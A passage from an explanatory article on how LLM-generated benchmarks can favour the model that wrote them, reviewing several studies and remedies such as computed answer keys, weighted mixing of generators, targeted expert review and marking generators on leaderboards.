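Wu and colleagues conclude that OpenAI's models had no special advantage, because DeepSeek-V3 scored higher on both sets and both models scored lower on DeepSeek-R1's claims. These results don't rule out an advantage, since a stronger model can score higher on both sets and still benefit from one of them. GPT-4o trailed DeepSeek-V3 by 0.36 points on o3's claims and by 2.07 on DeepSeek-R1's, so D is 1.7 points in favour of related models. The standard error is also about 1.7 points, so the result is compatible with no advantage or with one of up to 5 points.

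When one version is so easy that scores bunch near 100%, as they do on o3's claims, even the direction of D can depend on how researchers measure the gap. Measured in errors instead of points, GPT-4o made 35% more errors than DeepSeek-V3 on o3's claims and only 19% more on DeepSeek-R1's, so it did worse relative to DeepSeek-V3 on the claims written by its own relative, o3.

In another experiment, Wu and colleagues replaced o3 with MiniMax-M2 as the writer of reference texts for two writing tasks. The scores for GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and Mistral Large all changed by less than a point. However, o3 had written only 20 of the 85 references for each task, and experts had written the rest, so any effect on those 20 would have been only about a quarter as large in the overall score.

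*MultivationBench* (Chung, Chan and colleagues, 2026) shows how easily a model's general strength can be mistaken for bias in its favor. The benchmark tests models on why characters in picture stories behave as they do. Grok and Gemini models helped build it, and versions of both were also evaluated on it. As a group, these versions scored 5.88 percentage points higher than the six other evaluated models on exact matches with the answer key.

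The benchmark has two kinds of question, which help test whether that lead reflects an unfair advantage for the generators. In the "definition" questions, the options are standard categories from psychology, such as the need for safety. In the "practical" questions, Grok and Gemini wrote the options to fit the story. Human annotators set the answer keys for both. If writing the options helped the generators, their lead should be larger on the practical questions. Chung and colleagues found that it was larger by only 0.77 points, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.42 to 1.95. On F1, which gives partial credit, their lead was 1.99 points smaller on the practical questions.

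Most of the generators' overall lead therefore probably does not come from the options they wrote. The size of the lead also depends heavily on which other models took part. One of the six, Nvidia's small Nemotron Nano model, matched the key on only 8.4% of questions. Leaving it out would cut the gap between the two groups' averages by more than half.

This design needs no second generator, but it can't detect an advantage from familiar topics. Grok and Gemini chose the behaviours to ask about in both kinds of question, so any such advantage would cancel out. The average of the two generators also hides a large difference between them. Gemini scored slightly higher on the practical questions than on the definitions, while Grok scored about 15 points lower. The confidence interval is narrow because there are 16,092 questions, but it doesn't measure how the result would vary with other generators.

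### Taking the answer key away from the generator

The most direct remedy is to compute the answer key with a query or an executable guideline rule, which keeps the generator's errors out of it.

Computing the answer key requires building and updating the graph or the rules, and it narrows the range of questions. Builders can reduce that work by having a model read the source, but then the key depends on the model's judgement again, as it did with Kimi's list of key findings. Even with computed keys, the generator still chooses the topics and wording.

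### Using several generators

*Silencer*, the source of several of the measurements of self-bias described earlier, also tests a way to reduce it. The method uses several generators and has four parts:

1. **Topics.** Each generator proposes topics and other features for the questions. It then merges its list with everyone else's and writes questions from the merged list.
2. **Wording.** A randomly chosen generator rewords each question without changing its meaning.
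3. **Keys.** All the generators answer each question. The original author compares their answers and reasoning, then settles the key.
4. **Mixing.** A program combines questions from all the generators into one benchmark, taking more from the generators whose results agree best with those of the group.

The mixing step needs no human-made benchmark. Let x(i, j) be model i's relative score on the questions written by generator j, and let α(j) be the share of questions taken from that generator. With T generators, every share starts at 1/T. The program calculates each model's score on the mixture:

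x̄(i) = Σ_j α(j) · x(i, j)

The program then calculates, for each generator, the correlation between the models' scores on that generator's questions and their scores on the mixture, and uses it as the generator's new weight. It sets negative correlations to zero and adds a tiny positive number to every weight so that none is zero. It divides the weights by their sum to get the new shares, then repeats the calculation until the shares stop changing.

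For example, if three generators have correlations of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.3, their new shares are 45%, 40% and 15%. If the shares did not change again, a 200-question benchmark would include 90, 80 and 30 questions from them, respectively. Yuan and colleagues also tried weighting generators by their accuracy or by a direct estimate of their self-bias, but the correlation method tracked the true self-bias best.

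The table shows the average self-bias with different parts of the method in place.

| Method | Mathematics | Language understanding | Commonsense reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| One generator, no remedy | 0.121 | 0.080 | 0.110 |
| Merged topics only | 0.118 | 0.075 | 0.106 |
| Rewording only | 0.107 | 0.076 | 0.111 |
| Revised keys only | 0.111 | 0.058 | 0.102 |
| All three | 0.100 | 0.052 | 0.093 |
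| All three, equal mixture | 0.022 | 0.008 | 0.018 |
| All three, weighted mixture | 0.014 | 0.001 | 0.005 |

Mixing the generators' questions accounted for most of the reduction in self-bias. The other three parts together removed only 15% to 36% of the bias, even though they target its three known sources. Revising the keys helped most in language understanding, but in mathematics it reduced the bias slightly less than rewording did, perhaps because few of the keys improved. As graded by o3-mini, the share of correct keys rose only from 87.7% to 89.2%, and for Gemini 2.0 Flash it fell from 90.0% to 89.1%.

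The full method also made the generated benchmarks agree better with human-made ones. Across the three tasks and two ways of writing questions, the average correlation between models' scores on the two kinds of benchmark rose from 0.655 to 0.833. The share of the variation in human-benchmark scores that the generated benchmarks account for (the square of the correlation) therefore rose from about 43% to 69%. This is a large improvement, but many pairs of models with similar scores could still rank in a different order on the two kinds of benchmark. The human-made benchmarks are also an imperfect standard because some of the models may have seen their questions in training.

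Mixing generators reduces self-bias because each model writes a smaller share of the questions. If a model has an advantage only on the questions it wrote, and those make up a seventh of the benchmark, its overall advantage is a seventh of what it would be if it had written them all. With an equal mixture, the remaining self-bias was 0.031 for three generators and 0.008 for seven. Weighting hardly helped with three generators (0.030), because the program could not reliably estimate which was most biased. A benchmark builder with only three generators might as well take equal numbers of questions from each.

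However, the self-bias figures may overstate the benefit of mixing. The formula compares a model with the average of the reference models, which come from a pool that includes the generators. If every reference model had contributed questions, their self-biases on the mixture would average zero, even if they shared a large advantage over an outside model. At most seven of the 16 models in the reference pool were generators, so this can explain only part of the fall in self-bias. The correlation with human-made benchmarks, which does not have this problem, also improved, and that is good evidence that the method works.

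A company whose model wrote none of the questions should still be cautious, because in a mixture from five generators, each generator has a small advantage on the fifth of the questions it wrote, and the company's model has none. The weighting can also go wrong if most of the generators share an error, because a generator that avoids the error will agree less with the group, and the program will take fewer questions from it.

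Yuan and colleagues estimate that the method uses about 30% more tokens. In a medical benchmark, any symbolic check would also have to cover the reworded text, for instance by translating it back into a query. Revising keys by comparing models' answers is also risky, because if many models give the same outdated answer, the builder could replace a correct key with a wrong one. The builder can avoid this by setting the key from a query or a source passage and using the other models' answers only to flag questions for review.

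### Sending the right questions to experts

Experts can correct wrong answer keys and reject distractors that are also right, but their time is expensive, and they may approve a model's writing too readily. For *Sci2Pol*, political scientists checked 2,756 labelled items that o3 had helped to write and corrected only three. o3 may have made almost no mistakes on these tasks, or the reviewers may have tended to accept its labels.

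Review is more useful when it focuses on questions that can affect the ranking. A wrong key changes the gap between two models only if one of them matches the key and the other doesn't. Take the earlier invented example, in which 10% of the keys are wrong. The generator and an unrelated model each match 80% of the correct keys, but the generator matches 70% of the wrong ones and the unrelated model only 30%. If their matches are independent, the questions divide as follows:

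| Who matches the key | Correct keys | Wrong keys |
|---|---|---|
| Both models | 57.6% | 2.1% |
| Generator only | 14.4% | 4.9% |
| Unrelated model only | 14.4% | 0.9% |
| Neither | 3.6% | 2.1% |

The generator's bonus of 4 points is the difference between 4.9% and 0.9%. If experts review every question where only one of the two models matched the key, they read 34.6% of the benchmark and find 58% of the wrong keys. Correcting those keys removes the generator's entire bonus over this model. The remaining 42% of wrong keys affect both models' scores equally, but a model that is always right would still lose points on them, so experts should also check a random sample of the other questions.

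Reviewers need to check disagreements in both directions. If they check only questions where the generator alone matched the answer key, their corrections can lower its score but never raise it. The HealthBranches audit covered only questions that Llama 3.3 70B had missed, so its corrections could only raise that model's score.

Comparing more models would give experts more disagreements to read. A builder could limit the work by checking the generator against two or three unrelated models whose scores are close to its own, since a small bias would be enough to change which model ranks higher.

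### Excluding or marking the generator

A builder can also leave the generator off the leaderboard. This takes almost no effort and completely removes the generator's advantage from the ranking. But builders usually choose a strong model as the generator, so the leaderboard will lack a score that readers are likely to care about. If ClinIQLink had excluded Llama 3.3 70B, Mistral Large would have come first, 0.2 points ahead of Phi-4.

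Excluding the generator also leaves open whether to exclude related models. Llama 4 Scout belongs to the same family as the generator, and other developers may have trained their models on Llama's output without disclosing it. Excluding every model that might be related would remove many models to prevent an advantage that may be tiny.

A milder option is to mark each score on the leaderboard to show whether the model, or a known relative, wrote, checked or judged any of the items. Readers could then be more suspicious of a narrow lead by the generator than of a wide one. At present, they often have to find this information in the accompanying paper. Chung and colleagues, for example, disclose in their limitations that Grok and Gemini helped build the benchmark and were also tested on it, and that their analysis cannot rule out every effect of this. But marking does not correct a score, so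 readers still have to guess how large the advantage is.

When a benchmark has several generators, the builder can instead leave only a model's own questions out of its score. If five generators contribute 200 questions each, each generator would be scored on the 800 that the others wrote. These sets may differ in difficulty, so the builder should compare each generator with anchors on the same 800 questions. Scoring on 800 questions rather than 1,000 widens the margin of error by about 12%. A generator could still have an advantage on questions written by a related model, unless the builder left those out too.

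### Why the results can differ

*Silencer* found clear self-bias, while *Synthetic Hospital* found none in its swap and *MultivationBench* found none in its comparison. These results are compatible because the experiments tested different parts of a benchmark. In *Silencer*, the generators wrote the questions and set the keys from their own knowledge. In *Synthetic Hospital*, the keys stayed fixed while the text changed, and in *MultivationBench*, people set the keys. Neither of these two experiments could show a model gaining points by repeating its own wrong keys.

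They could have detected an advantage from wording or answer options. For wording, the estimates by Yuan and colleagues correspond to about 1.2 percentage points in mathematics and 0.4 in language understanding when the reference models average 60%. The swap in *Synthetic Hospital* was too small to detect effects of that size. For instance, if the change in a model's score varied between items with a standard deviation of 20 points, the 95% margin of error for 100 items would be about 4 points.

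A generator's advantage may also depend on which model is used. A current model given the same questions as the older generators in *Silencer* would probably make fewer errors and so have fewer to repeat. The advantage could return if builders asked it for much harder questions, because its answer keys would be less reliable.

A fuller version of the *Synthetic Hospital* experiment could separate the effects of wording and keys. GPT 5.3 would rewrite the records as before, but it would also read the original exam questions and label the key findings itself. Combining each model's wording with each model's keys would give four versions of the benchmark. If Kimi's margin over Claude and GLM changed with the keys but not with the wording, its advantage would come from its choice of key findings. Physicians could then examine the findings that only one of the two generators had labelled as key.
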